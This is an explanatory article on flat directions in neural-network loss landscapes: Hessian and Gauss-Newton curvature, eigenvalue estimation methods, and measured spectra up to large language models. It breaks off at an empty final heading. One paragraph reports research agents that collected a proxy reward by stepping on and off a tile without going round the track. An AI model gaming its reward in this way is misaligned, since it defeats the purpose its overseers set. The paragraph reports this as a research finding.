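# Flat directions in neural network loss landscapes: why many weight changes barely alter predictions

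## Flat directions, curvature and unchanged predictions

A flat direction of a neural network is a way of changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, that leaves its error on the training data almost the same. A network with a million weights can be changed in a million independent directions. In trained networks, a few of these typically alter the outputs a great deal, while very many barely alter them. The topic belongs to the study of loss landscapes, in which researchers treat the error as a height above the space of all possible weights and examine the shape of that surface around the point where training stopped. Engineers encounter flat directions when they delete weights or store them at lower precision, and statisticians encounter them when they study how tightly the data constrain a network's predictions.

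People often confuse flat directions with flat minima and with unchanged predictions. A trained network is at a flat minimum if small weight changes in every direction raise its loss only slightly. Its predictions are unchanged only if its outputs stay the same. Small examples show that a network can have many flat directions without being at a flat minimum, and that its predictions can change while its error stays the same.

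### Weights, loss and curvature

A neural network takes an input, say a picture, combines it with the weights and returns an output, say a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Training searches for weights whose outputs match the known answers, or labels, in a dataset. The loss is the single number that measures the mismatch. With squared error, for instance, one takes the difference between output and label on each example, squares it, often halves it, and then adds up or averages over the examples. (Adding up instead of averaging multiplies every curvature below by the number of examples, so figures from different papers need care.)

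Parameter space has one axis per weight, and each point in it is one setting of all the network's weights. Moving along a direction in this space changes many weights together in fixed proportions, for example raising one by 0.3 for every 0.1 that another is lowered. Changing one weight alone is a special case.

The gradient collects the slopes of the loss along all the axes. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights a little way against the gradient, over and over. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so slope no longer separates one direction from another. Curvature does. The Hessian, written H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, with one row and one column per weight, and it gives the curvature in every direction. If w is the current setting, d a small change and g the gradient, then

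L(w + d) = L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd + terms of third and higher order.

At a minimum g·d drops out, and the quadratic term is the leading cost of the step.

Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the curvature in that direction. If a step has components c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors, the second-order change in loss is ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …), with no cross-terms. For a step of length r along a single eigenvector, this is ½λr². A direction is stiff if λ is large and flat if λ is zero or below some stated threshold. The eigenvectors with λ = 0 span the null space.

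The dearest step of length r runs along the top eigenvector and costs ½r²λmax. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which uses this expansion to study how sensitive trained networks are to changes in their weights, attaches a caution to it. Away from an exact minimum, the gradient term is still there, and a measured rise in loss mixes slope with curvature. That is the usual situation in practice, since few training runs end at an exact minimum. (Estimating the eigenvalues of a network with millions of weights is a problem in itself, which the next section takes up.)

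### A model with two weights

The smallest useful example is the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x. If its only training example has input 1 and label 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) fits perfectly.

The second derivatives of this loss are w₂² with respect to w₁, w₁² with respect to w₂, and 2w₁w₂ − 1 with respect to both. At (1, 1) all of them equal 1, so H is a two-by-two matrix of ones. Its eigenvalues are 2, along (1, 1)/√2, and 0, along (1, −1)/√2. (Dividing by √2 gives each direction length 1.) The direction that raises both weights equally is stiff, and the direction that raises one while lowering the other by the same amount is flat.

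A step of length 0.1 changes each weight by about 0.0707. Along the flat direction the weights become 1.0707 and 0.9293, whose product is 0.995, so the output changes by 0.005. Along the stiff direction both weights become 1.0707, the product is about 1.146, and the output changes by about 0.146, roughly thirty times as much. Longer steps give a less tidy picture:

| Step length | Output, flat direction | Loss, flat direction | Output, stiff direction | Loss, stiff direction |
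|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0000125 | 1.146 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.0078 | 1.832 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.914 | 1.832 |

After a step of length t along the flat direction (1, −1)/√2, the product is exactly 1 − t²/2 and the loss is t⁴/8, so the output has halved by the time t reaches 1. The Hessian captures only terms in t², and this loss has none, so the curvature along this direction is zero. Zero curvature means that the loss is flat to second order around the starting point, but a long step can still change the output.

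The settings that fit perfectly, such as (2, ½) and (4, ¼), form the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, a curved valley floor in parameter space. The flat direction at (1, 1) is tangent to this hyperbola, so a straight step in that direction leaves the curve. If the step raises w₁ to 1.0707, it lowers w₂ to 0.9293, but staying on the curve requires 0.9340. The flat direction also changes along the curve, and at (2, ½) it points along (4, −1).

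Moving far along such a valley requires repeated course corrections. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) do this for real networks in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They take a small step inside the null space, then run a few steps of gradient descent on a loss that measures how far the outputs have drifted from those of the original network. If the remaining drift exceeds a tolerance, they compute a new null space at the new weights. Correction is needed even when the eigenvalue is exactly zero, because the higher-order terms remain.

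A zero eigenvalue does not guarantee a valley either. For example, the model f(x) = w²x with the input 1 and the label 0 has loss ½w⁴. The curvature at w = 0 is zero, but every other value of w changes the output. The two-weight model has a valley because of a symmetry, which is a change of weights that leaves the network's function exactly the same. In that model, multiplying w₁ by any nonzero number and dividing w₂ by the same number keeps the output the same for every input x.

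### From the loss to the outputs

In the two-weight model, weight changes that keep the loss at zero also keep the output fixed, because only one output gives zero loss. When the fit is imperfect, the outputs can change while the loss stays the same. For example, suppose an artificial model has a single weight w, its outputs on two training examples are cos w and sin w, and both labels are 0. The loss is ½(cos²w + sin²w), which equals ½ for every w, so the Hessian is zero everywhere even though each output varies between −1 and 1.

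How much this matters in practice depends on how well the network fits its training data. Readers of the online essay *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* objected that a network's behaviour could change while its loss stayed constant. The essay's author agreed that this is possible at a local minimum, though probably very rare, but pointed out that it cannot happen on the training data when a regression task reaches its global minimum of zero loss. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a score instead of labelled answers, the reward constrains behaviour much less. Huang and colleagues took agents trained to go round a small race track and changed their weights to preserve a proxy reward while making their actions as different as possible. In three of ten runs, the agent stepped on and off a single tile, collecting the proxy reward without making progress round the track.

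To see when flatness does protect the outputs, split the Hessian in two. Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian on example i, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Let Aᵢ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Applying the chain rule twice gives

H = Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + Σᵢ Σₖ (∂ℓᵢ/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ(xᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and fₖ the k-th output. The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It depends on how the outputs respond to the weights. The other sum, the residual term, takes the curvature of each output as a function of the weights and multiplies it by how strongly the loss still pulls on that output. As Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, notes, the residual term vanishes if the network fits the data perfectly, and also if its outputs are linear in the weights.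 In the cosine model neither is true. There G equals sin²w + cos²w = 1 and the residual term equals −1, and the Hessian is zero only because the two cancel.

Suppose that G itself has zero curvature along some direction v. For halved squared error, Aᵢ is the identity matrix, and the curvature vᵀGv is the sum over all examples of ‖Jᵢv‖². This sum is zero only if every Jᵢv is zero. Since Jᵢv is the rate at which the outputs on example i change when the weights move along v, no training output changes to first order. Any remaining change grows with the square of the step, as the 0.005 did in the two-weight model. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* describes the same fact geometrically. Each training output has its own gradient, an arrow in parameter space along which that output rises fastest, and a step at right angles to all the arrows leaves every output unchanged to first order.

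For models that are linear in their weights, the result is exact at any distance. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) prove in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* that a linear model with k weights and n < k training examples has a (k − n)-dimensional space of directions along which the training predictions do not change. In a nonlinear network, the null space is only tangent to the set of weights that give the same training predictions. Miani shows that any smooth path that keeps the training outputs constant must, at each point, run along the null space of G at that point.

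Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zero curvature in G therefore allows the scores to shift together, while the probabilities stay fixed to first order. The Fisher information matrix measures how fast a predicted probability distribution changes as the parameters move. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) derives the condition under which G equals this matrix, which is that Aᵢ must not depend on the label. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both satisfy it. For these losses, ½dᵀGd does not depend on the labels and is, to leading order, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between the predictions before and after the step d.

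This makes G the better tool away from a minimum. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, point out that a continuous symmetry of the network's function gives G a zero eigenvalue at any weights, but guarantees one for the Hessian only where the gradient vanishes. In the two-weight model at (2, 2), for example, the output is 4, which is 3 too high. G has eigenvalues 8 and 0, with the zero along (1, −1)/√2 as before. The Hessian has eigenvalues 11 and −3, with the −3 along that same direction. A straight step along it leaves the curve w₁w₂ = 4 and slightly lowers the product, bringing the output closer to its target, so the loss curves downwards. Kühn and Rosenow also note that replacing the labels with the network's current outputs would make the Hessian exactly equal to G. The drift loss of Huang and colleagues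 uses that replacement, with squared error, so it measures changes in the outputs whether or not the original network was accurate.

The argument guarantees unchanged predictions only for the examples used to compute G, and only to the extent that the curvature is really zero. A small eigenvalue of G limits the total change in the outputs, but not how that change is distributed among the examples. Suppose that the loss averages over a million examples with one output each, and that the curvature of G along some direction is 0.00001. If every output changes equally, each moves at a rate of about 0.003 per unit of step. But the curvature would be the same if one output moved at a rate of about 3.2 and the other 999,999 stayed fixed.

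A weight change that leaves predictions unchanged on the training data can still alter them on other inputs. Miani gives the example of a straight line, f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂, with a single training point at x = ⅓ and the label 1. Every setting with θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 3 fits that point, including the constant function 1 and the line 3x, which differ by 2 at x = 1. Moving between these settings follows an exactly flat direction on the data, but it is not a symmetry because the function changes elsewhere. Adding data reduces the number of such directions but does not remove symmetries. For trained networks, how far flatness on the training set carries over to other inputs must be measured. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found that the Jacobian on test images also has a fairly large approximate null space, which is encouraging, but Huang and colleagues warn that matching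 outputs on a finite set of inputs guarantees nothing about unseen ones, especially when the new inputs come from a different source.

### What a random change of weights costs

The eigenvectors are usually unknown. Rounding errors and added noise push the weights in directions largely unrelated to them, so it helps to know how much a step in a random direction raises the loss.

Take a step d = ru, where r is its length and u is a unit vector drawn at random, with no preference for any direction, in a space of p dimensions. At a minimum its cost is about ½r²uᵀHu, or ½r² times the sum of λᵢuᵢ², where uᵢ is now the component of u along the i-th eigenvector. The squares uᵢ² always add up to 1, because u has length 1. Since no direction is special, they all have the same average, which must be 1/p. The average cost is therefore

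r² tr(H) / (2p),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the eigenvalues. So a random step pays for the average curvature, while a step along the top eigenvector pays for the largest. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, set the two formulas side by side, with an error that shrinks as r³.

A made-up spectrum with 100 eigenvalues of 10 and a million eigenvalues of 0.00001 has a trace of 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 and p = 1,000,100. A random step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0005 on average. A step of the same length along one of the top eigenvectors raises it by 5, about ten thousand times more. Along one of the flat eigenvectors, the increase is 0.000005.

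The 100 stiff directions still account for 99 per cent of the small rise in loss from the random step. The rise is small because, on average, only one ten-thousandth of the step's squared length lies along those directions. It also varies little from one random step to another. Because 100 stiff directions contribute to it, its standard deviation is about 14 per cent of the mean, so roughly two random steps in three raise the loss by between 0.00043 and 0.00058. With just one stiff direction, the rise would vary much more.

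The increase in loss depends on a step's length as well as its direction. A step of length 1 spread over a million weights moves each of them by only about 0.001. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight, the formula gives an average loss increase of σ²tr(H)/2. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses this version in a proof about transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The proof keeps σ small enough that, with high probability, no unit in the network switches between active and inactive, since the quadratic approximation would fail if one did. With the spectrum above, σ = 0.001 again gives an increase of 0.0005. Raising σ to 0.1 gives about 5, as much as a unit step in the worst direction. A step of the same total length, about 100, taken entirely within the flat directions would raise the loss by only 0.05,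 if the quadratic approximation still held that far out.

For squared error, the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, so how much a random step raises the loss at a good fit depends on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights overall. An appendix to *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) uses this to argue that networks with smaller Jacobians are in broader minima. The rest of the Hessian's trace depends on the labels, and its relative size shrinks as the fit improves.

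### Flat directions at a sharp minimum

The made-up spectrum has a million flat directions, yet a unit step in the worst direction raises the loss by 5. A network of the same size whose eigenvalues are all about 0.001 has the same trace, and a random unit step raises its loss by the same amount on average. But its worst unit step raises the loss by only 0.0005, so only the second network is at a flat minimum in every sense.

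The term "flat minimum" therefore needs a definition. Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that earlier work on sharpness had treated as one. The loss after the worst step of a given length depends on the largest eigenvalue, and the loss after an average step depends on the trace. The third quantity is the loss after a step along the gradient, which approximates the worst step with less computation. Penalising it favours minima whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is low. Training therefore leads to different minima depending on which quantity is penalised, and none of the three measures the number of flat directions. Maddox and colleagues add that some authors use flatness to mean the volume of the low-loss region, while others mean how quickly the loss rises away from the minimum.

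The number of flat directions can depend heavily on the threshold used to count them. Huang and colleagues call a direction flat if its eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest one, and that fraction ranges from one in a thousand to one in ten million across their experiments. For the spectrum with 100 eigenvalues of 10, a fraction of one in a thousand gives a cut-off of 0.01, so all million small eigenvalues count as flat. At one in ten million, the cut-off is 0.000001 and none of them do. The network with equal eigenvalues is the flatter minimum of the two, but it has no flat directions at either setting because every eigenvalue equals the largest. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues use a cut-off based on the outputs instead. They call a direction flat if moving along it by 1 per cent of the length of the whole weight vector raises the drift loss by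 no more than 0.05.

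## How curvature is measured and what the spectra show

Counting flat directions requires the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Decomposing the full matrix to get them is practical only for very small networks, because with p weights the matrix has p² entries and decomposing it takes time proportional to p³. Huang and colleagues report that the full Hessian of a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step and carries an internal state) with 4,611 weights fills 85 megabytes, and a processor decomposes it in ten seconds. The Hessian of their image model, which has 22 million weights, would fill about two petabytes and take months to assemble. Larger networks need methods that never store the matrix.

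### Hessian-vector products

These methods all rely on the Hessian-vector product. For a direction v, the vector Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. In 1994, Barak Pearlmutter described an exact way to compute it. His method computes the gradient g, takes the dot product g·v, and differentiates it with respect to the weights. Since v is fixed, the result is Hv. This takes as much computation as one or a few gradient evaluations, and the memory grows with the number of weights p instead of p². The dot product of v and Hv is vᵀHv, which is the curvature along v if v has length 1.

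A cruder method needs only ordinary gradients. It computes the gradient at two points, one a small distance ε forwards along v from the current weights and the other the same distance backwards, then subtracts the second gradient from the first and divides by 2ε. In the two-weight model of the previous section, the gradient is (w₁w₂ − 1)(w₂, w₁). Starting from (1, 1) with v = (1, 0), the forward step gives the gradient (ε, ε + ε²) and the backward step gives (−ε, −ε + ε²). Their difference divided by 2ε is (1, 1), which is the first column of the Hessian.

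Large language models often require this cruder method because the fast code they use for attention, the operation that relates words to one another, usually doesn't support second derivatives (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*). Finite steps avoid that problem but introduce an error that depends on ε. If ε is too large, the curvature changes over the step. If it is too small, the two gradients are almost equal and their difference is mostly rounding error. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, balance the two errors. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, they put the best step at 0.001 to 0.01, with a typical error in Hv of about 0.00001. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the best step is about 0.1 and the error about 0.01.

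### From products to eigenvalues

Multiplying a random vector by H again and again stretches its component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue every time. After enough rounds the direction with the largest curvature, positive or negative, dominates. Lanczos iteration uses the same products more efficiently by keeping the intermediate vectors. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length 1 and compute Hq₁.
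2. Record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁ and subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁, which leaves a remainder perpendicular to q₁.
3. Record the remainder's length β₂ and rescale it to length 1, which gives q₂.
4. Multiply q₂ by H, subtract the parts along q₂ and q₁, and continue in the same way.

After m steps, the α's on the diagonal and the β's beside it form an m-by-m matrix T. Its eigenvalues approximate those of H, usually best at the two ends of the spectrum. For the two-weight model, starting from (1, 0), two steps give α₁ = α₂ = 1 and β₂ = 1. T is then the two-by-two matrix of ones, whose eigenvalues, 2 and 0, are those of H.

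In exact arithmetic, each new vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property, and the iteration then produces duplicates, called "ghosts", of eigenvalues it has already found. Subtracting each new vector's components along all earlier vectors prevents this, but requires storing all of them.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates how all of the Hessian's millions of eigenvalues are distributed, which a few dozen eigenvalues cannot show. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) brought this older technique to large image networks. The density it estimates is the average of narrow bell curves, one centered on each eigenvalue. The procedure starts from a random vector, whose squared length is on average split equally among the eigenvectors, so it samples the whole spectrum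 evenly. The eigenvalues of T then act as m representative points, each weighted by the squared first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of T. In the two-weight model, both points get weight ½, which correctly puts half the spectrum at 2 and half at 0. In general, m points reproduce the average of any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 over the part of the spectrum that the starting vector samples. Averaging the results from a few random vectors gives the density estimate.

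Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough that they could also compute the exact spectrum. With ten random vectors and 90 Lanczos steps for each, the total area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012, where the area under each curve is 1. The method needs many passes through the data. For the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the computation for one random vector took about half as long as training the network.

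The trace takes much less computation to estimate. If the entries of a random vector v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀHv is exactly tr(H), so a single product Hv gives an unbiased estimate. For Gaussian entries, the variance of that estimate is twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With the made-up spectrum of the previous section (100 eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.00001), a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 141 around the true trace of 1,010, and averaging a hundred estimates reduces that to about 14. Similarly, the average of each entry of v times the matching entry of Hv gives the diagonal of H. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (Ilin, 2025) estimates the diagonal for language models from sampled products of this kind.

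### Why the smallest eigenvalues are the hardest

All of these tools work less well near zero. Lanczos iteration finds the ends of the spectrum first, and zero usually lies in the crowded interior because trained networks tend to have some negative eigenvalues. The density estimate also blurs any detail narrower than the bell curves it uses. Ghorbani and colleagues used a variance of 0.00001, or a standard deviation of about 0.003, so their curves cannot distinguish eigenvalues of 0.001, 0.000001 and exactly zero.

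Rounding also limits how small an eigenvalue can be measured, because the error in Hv does not shrink along with the eigenvalue. If the true curvature along v is 0.000001 and the product has an error of 0.00001, the error is ten times the curvature. In bfloat16, with errors near 0.01, even an eigenvalue of 0.001 is too small to measure. A measured value near zero therefore often means only that the curvature is smaller than the error, and the measured sign may be wrong. For this reason, Huang and colleagues used a full decomposition in 64-bit arithmetic to count negative eigenvalues in their recurrent networks.

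Individual flat eigenvectors are even less certain than their eigenvalues. A small change to the Hessian can rotate an eigenvector further when its eigenvalue is closer to the neighbouring ones, and the gaps between eigenvalues in the bulk are tiny. Xie, Tang and colleagues calculate in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) that, for the spectra they measured, the upper bound on this rotation is about ten thousand times larger for the 1,000th eigenvector than for the tenth. A slightly different sample of data can therefore mix flat eigenvectors with one another while leaving the stiffest ones nearly unchanged.

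Huang and colleagues search for low curvature directly by adjusting a block of perpendicular vectors (64, for example) to make vᵀHv as small as possible. They apply this method to the Gauss-Newton matrix of their drift loss, which has no negative eigenvalues. On the Hessian of the ordinary training loss, the same search would favour directions of negative curvature over flat ones. All four of the recurrent networks they checked had several hundred negative eigenvalues out of 4,611 on the training loss, and none on the drift loss.

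### The first spectra

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact spectra for networks small enough to allow it. In their simplest experiment, networks with 18 to 434 weights learned to separate two clouds of points. After training, two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest at every network size, and adding weights only added eigenvalues at and around zero. Widening the clouds so that they overlapped, while keeping their centres fixed, increased the two large eigenvalues well beyond their variation across 5,000 random starting points. This suggests that the size of the large eigenvalues depended on the data, while the number near zero depended on the size of the network.

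In a follow-up, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) generated data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters and trained a network with two hidden layers to classify points by cluster. Each time, the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a visible gap equalled the number of classes. The usual description of a bulk near zero with a few outliers comes from this work. Some small negative eigenvalues remained even after training had stopped making progress, so these networks had not reached exact minima.

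Ghorbani and colleagues measured networks with more than ten million weights and confirmed many of these observations, but not all. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at the start of training and vanished within the first 1 per cent of training steps. Large isolated eigenvalues, or outliers, appeared quickly in networks without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales signals inside the network using statistics of the current batch of examples. Outliers were almost absent in networks with it. So a trained classifier need not have a separate group of outliers, and their number does not always indicate the number of classes. Around the same time, Vardan Papyan found a three-level hierarchy in the outliers.

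### How the bulk thins out

"Bulk near zero" describes a histogram in which one tall bar contains nearly all the eigenvalues. On a logarithmic scale, these eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, and more recent work has tried to determine the shape of their distribution.

Xie and colleagues plotted the largest 6,000 eigenvalues of LeNet, a small image classifier, against their rank, with both axes logarithmic. Apart from about ten outliers, the points fell close to a straight line with a slope near −1, so the k-th eigenvalue was roughly the largest one divided by k. Untrained networks did not follow this power law. They tested the fit statistically on only about the top 1,000 eigenvalues, partly because they considered estimates of near-zero ones inaccurate and computationally demanding. The test shows only that the data are compatible with a power law, and other smooth curves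 might pass the test too. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* and reported power-law spectra in large language models too.

The physics paper *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) looked further down the spectrum. It used the Fisher information matrix to study a 20-layer image classifier with about 270,000 weights, after the classifier had learned to label all its training images correctly. When estimated from n examples and C classes, this matrix has at most nC non-zero eigenvalues, which can be computed from a much smaller nC-by-nC matrix. With 1,500 images and ten classes, the smaller matrix has 15,000 rows instead of about 270,000.

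They found about as many stiff directions as classes, followed by a long tail in which the density of eigenvalues was close to 1/λ. With a density of 1/λ, each tenfold range, such as 0.01 to 0.1, contains the same number of eigenvalues. The tail took this form during training, as moderate eigenvalues became rarer and small ones more common. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the network could still learn them all, but it had more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer of the smallest. Memorising arbitrary labels apparently leaves a network with fewer very soft directions. The shortcut limits how far down the tail is visible, since an estimate from 1,500 images assigns an eigenvalue of exactly zero to at least 255,000 directions. Bauer and colleagues report that the spectrum stabilised quickly as they added images.

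The straight line of Xie and colleagues corresponds to a density of about 1/λ², with ten times as many eigenvalues in each decade as in the one above it, whereas the 1/λ law has the same number in each. The two laws need not conflict, because one describes the upper end of the spectrum and the other its lower tail, in different networks and for different matrices. But extending either law beyond its fitted range would give a very different count of flat directions.

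### A complete spectrum and the choice of threshold

Huang and colleagues trained five copies of a small recurrent network, from different starting points, to remember the latest non-zero signal on each of three channels. The network was small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue of each copy's full 4,611-by-4,611 Hessian, so they didn't need to extrapolate.

A few directions carried nearly all the curvature. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², summarises this concentration. It equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Here it was about 23, but this does not mean that 23 directions were stiff and the other 4,588 were flat, because squaring the eigenvalues makes the small ones almost irrelevant. For the made-up spectrum with 100 large eigenvalues, the ratio is about 102 if the other million eigenvalues are 0.00001 and 100 if they are zero.

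Below the top of the spectrum, the eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude. There was no gap at which to draw a line between flat and stiff, and the count of flat directions moved with the threshold:

| Threshold, as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue | Flat directions (median) | Share of all directions | Most that a unit step along one can add to the drift loss |
|---|---|---|---|
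| 1 in 100 | 4,565 | 99.0% | 0.054 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,418 | 95.8% | 0.0054 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,145 | 89.9% | 0.00054 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,684 | 79.9% | 0.000054 |
| 1 in a million | 2,896 | 62.8% | 0.0000054 |
| 1 in ten million | 1,701 | 36.9% | 0.00000054 |

The last column is half the threshold curvature, which is the second-order estimate of the change caused by a step of length 1. Between 37 and 99 per cent of the same network's directions are flat, depending on how much change in its outputs one considers negligible, so a statement such as "95 per cent of directions are flat" means little without its threshold.

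Going down the table, 147 eigenvalues lie between the first two thresholds, then 273, 461, 788 and 1,195 between the later pairs, so each decade holds 1.5 to 1.9 times as many as the one above it. Of the two laws, this is closer to a 1/λ density, which would give equal counts in every decade, than to 1/λ², which would give ten times as many in each lower decade. This is a rough comparison from one small network trained on a memory task, so it doesn't establish what happens in classifiers or language models.

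The gap that Sagun and colleagues saw in 2017 separated the class-related outliers from all the other eigenvalues. The eigenvalues below such a gap can still fade continuously towards zero, so we can't tell how many of the remaining directions are flat by counting the outliers.

### Language models

Most studies of curvature have used networks of around ten million weights, according to Kalra and colleagues, and iterative methods can need hundreds of Hessian-vector products. Their alternative lengthens a training step until the loss goes up. This takes fewer than ten evaluations of the loss, and they applied it to saved versions of a language model with 7 billion weights. When the loss is close to quadratic, the result for plain gradient descent is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. This average indicates how sharply the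 loss curves in the direction of training, but not how many directions are flat.

*HessFormer* (2025) divided the Hessian-vector products among several processors and estimated hundreds of leading eigenvalues for a language model with 70 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev extended such estimates to 120 billion weights. Models this large are spread over many processors, and gathering all the weights in one place would be impractical. In their method, each processor shifts its own share of the weights by ε, and the processors compute an ordinary gradient together. They then repeat this with a shift in the opposite direction. One product requires little more than two gradient computations. On a model with 32 billion weights, it took 22 seconds, compared with 90 using HessFormer.

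They first tested the procedure on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, using text from its training data. The spectrum depended on the step size ε. Isolated outliers appeared when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, with no outliers. Using thirty times as much text made little difference, which suggests that measuring the visible part of the spectrum does not require a large sample. A 1.4-billion-weight model from the same family gave consistent spectra over the same range of step sizes.

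Granziol and Juarev published one spectral density for the largest model, OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b. The plot's most striking feature is a set of very large negative eigenvalues. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so if these values are real, they must come from the residual term, and the model is not at a minimum of the loss on the text they used. Granziol and Juarev take this to mean that the model has not memorised the text, and suggest it may be connected to the model's tendency to make things up. They call the plot only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data.

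The measurement is severely limited as evidence about flat directions. It used ten Lanczos steps, so each random vector yields at most ten points to represent 120 billion eigenvalues. Ten points may locate the ends of the spectrum, but they cannot show how the bulk is distributed near zero. The text came in sequences of only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), far shorter than the model can handle. Rounding errors can also make the Lanczos vectors less perpendicular, and there was too little memory to correct for this, though Granziol and Juarev argue that ten steps are too few for rounding to distort the result visibly.

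The size of the step is a further reason for doubt. The step was ε = 0.0001 along a vector of length 1. Spread evenly over 120 billion weights, that moves each weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of 0.02 would round back to its old value. A vector concentrated on fewer weights would move those further. In the 160-million-weight model, a step of 0.00001 spread evenly moves each weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and that was one of the settings at which the outliers disappeared. The large negative eigenvalues need to be confirmed with longer steps before anyone relies on them heavily.

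### How much curvature couples different layers

Many practical methods avoid computing the full Hessian H by assuming that it is block-diagonal, so that curvature couples weights within a layer but not across layers. Compression methods in particular often treat each layer separately. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption by multiplying H by random vectors v. For each layer, they computed Hv and kept only the entries for that layer. They then set v to zero outside the layer and computed those entries again. If H were block-diagonal, the two results would match, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of 1.

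The block-diagonal approximation had a mean relative error of 0.94 and a mean cosine similarity of 0.31 on Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers. On a 24-layer coding model with 1.3 billion weights, which the researchers had fine-tuned on programming problems, the figures were 1.21 and 0.004. They conclude that block-diagonal approximations can fail catastrophically.

The first error is large partly because there are so many layers. One layer's share of Hv is a sum of 28 contributions, one from its own weights and 27 from the other layers. If all 28 had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, their squared lengths would add up, and leaving out the other 27 would produce a relative error of √(27/28), or about 0.98, and a cosine similarity of √(1/28), or about 0.19. The measured values of 0.94 and 0.31 are somewhat better. They correspond to an own-layer contribution with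 roughly three times the squared length of a typical contribution from another layer, which is still less than the other 27 combined.

This may explain why other work describes the same kind of matrix so differently. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) cites reports of nearly block-diagonal Hessians in two smaller language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, and an earlier finding that the pattern disappears under squared-error loss. An image of the matrix can show bright blocks on the diagonal and faint ones elsewhere, but the faint blocks can still dominate a product with a random vector because there are so many of them. Studies may also define a block differently.

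The figures for the coding model are harder to interpret. If the layers' contributions were unrelated, the error could not exceed 1. For the error to be 1.21 with a cosine near zero, the other layers would have to cancel each layer's own contribution almost exactly, on average across the network. Rounding noise is a simpler explanation. Two measurements of independent noise of equal size would have a relative error of about 1.41 and a cosine of zero. Granziol and Juarev trained the model in mixed precision and expect an error of about 0.01 from bfloat16, which is larger than the average absolute difference of 0.004 in this experiment. Computing the same product twice with slightly different steps would show how much of the 1.21 is noise. Until then, the Qwen result is the better evidence of coupling between layers.

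How much this coupling matters depends on how the weights change. If only one layer changes, its own block gives the entire second-order change in loss. If every weight receives independent random noise with mean zero, the cross-layer terms average out, because the expected change in loss depends only on the trace, which lies entirely within the diagonal blocks. The approximation goes wrong when changes in several layers are coordinated, since a change in one layer can then compensate for a change in another. The flat direction in the two-weight model is such a coordinated change. The model has one weight per layer, and its Hessian has 1 in every position, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. Keeping only the diagonal blocks makes both eigenvalues 1, so the flat direction disappears.

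## What happens to predictions when weights move along flat directions

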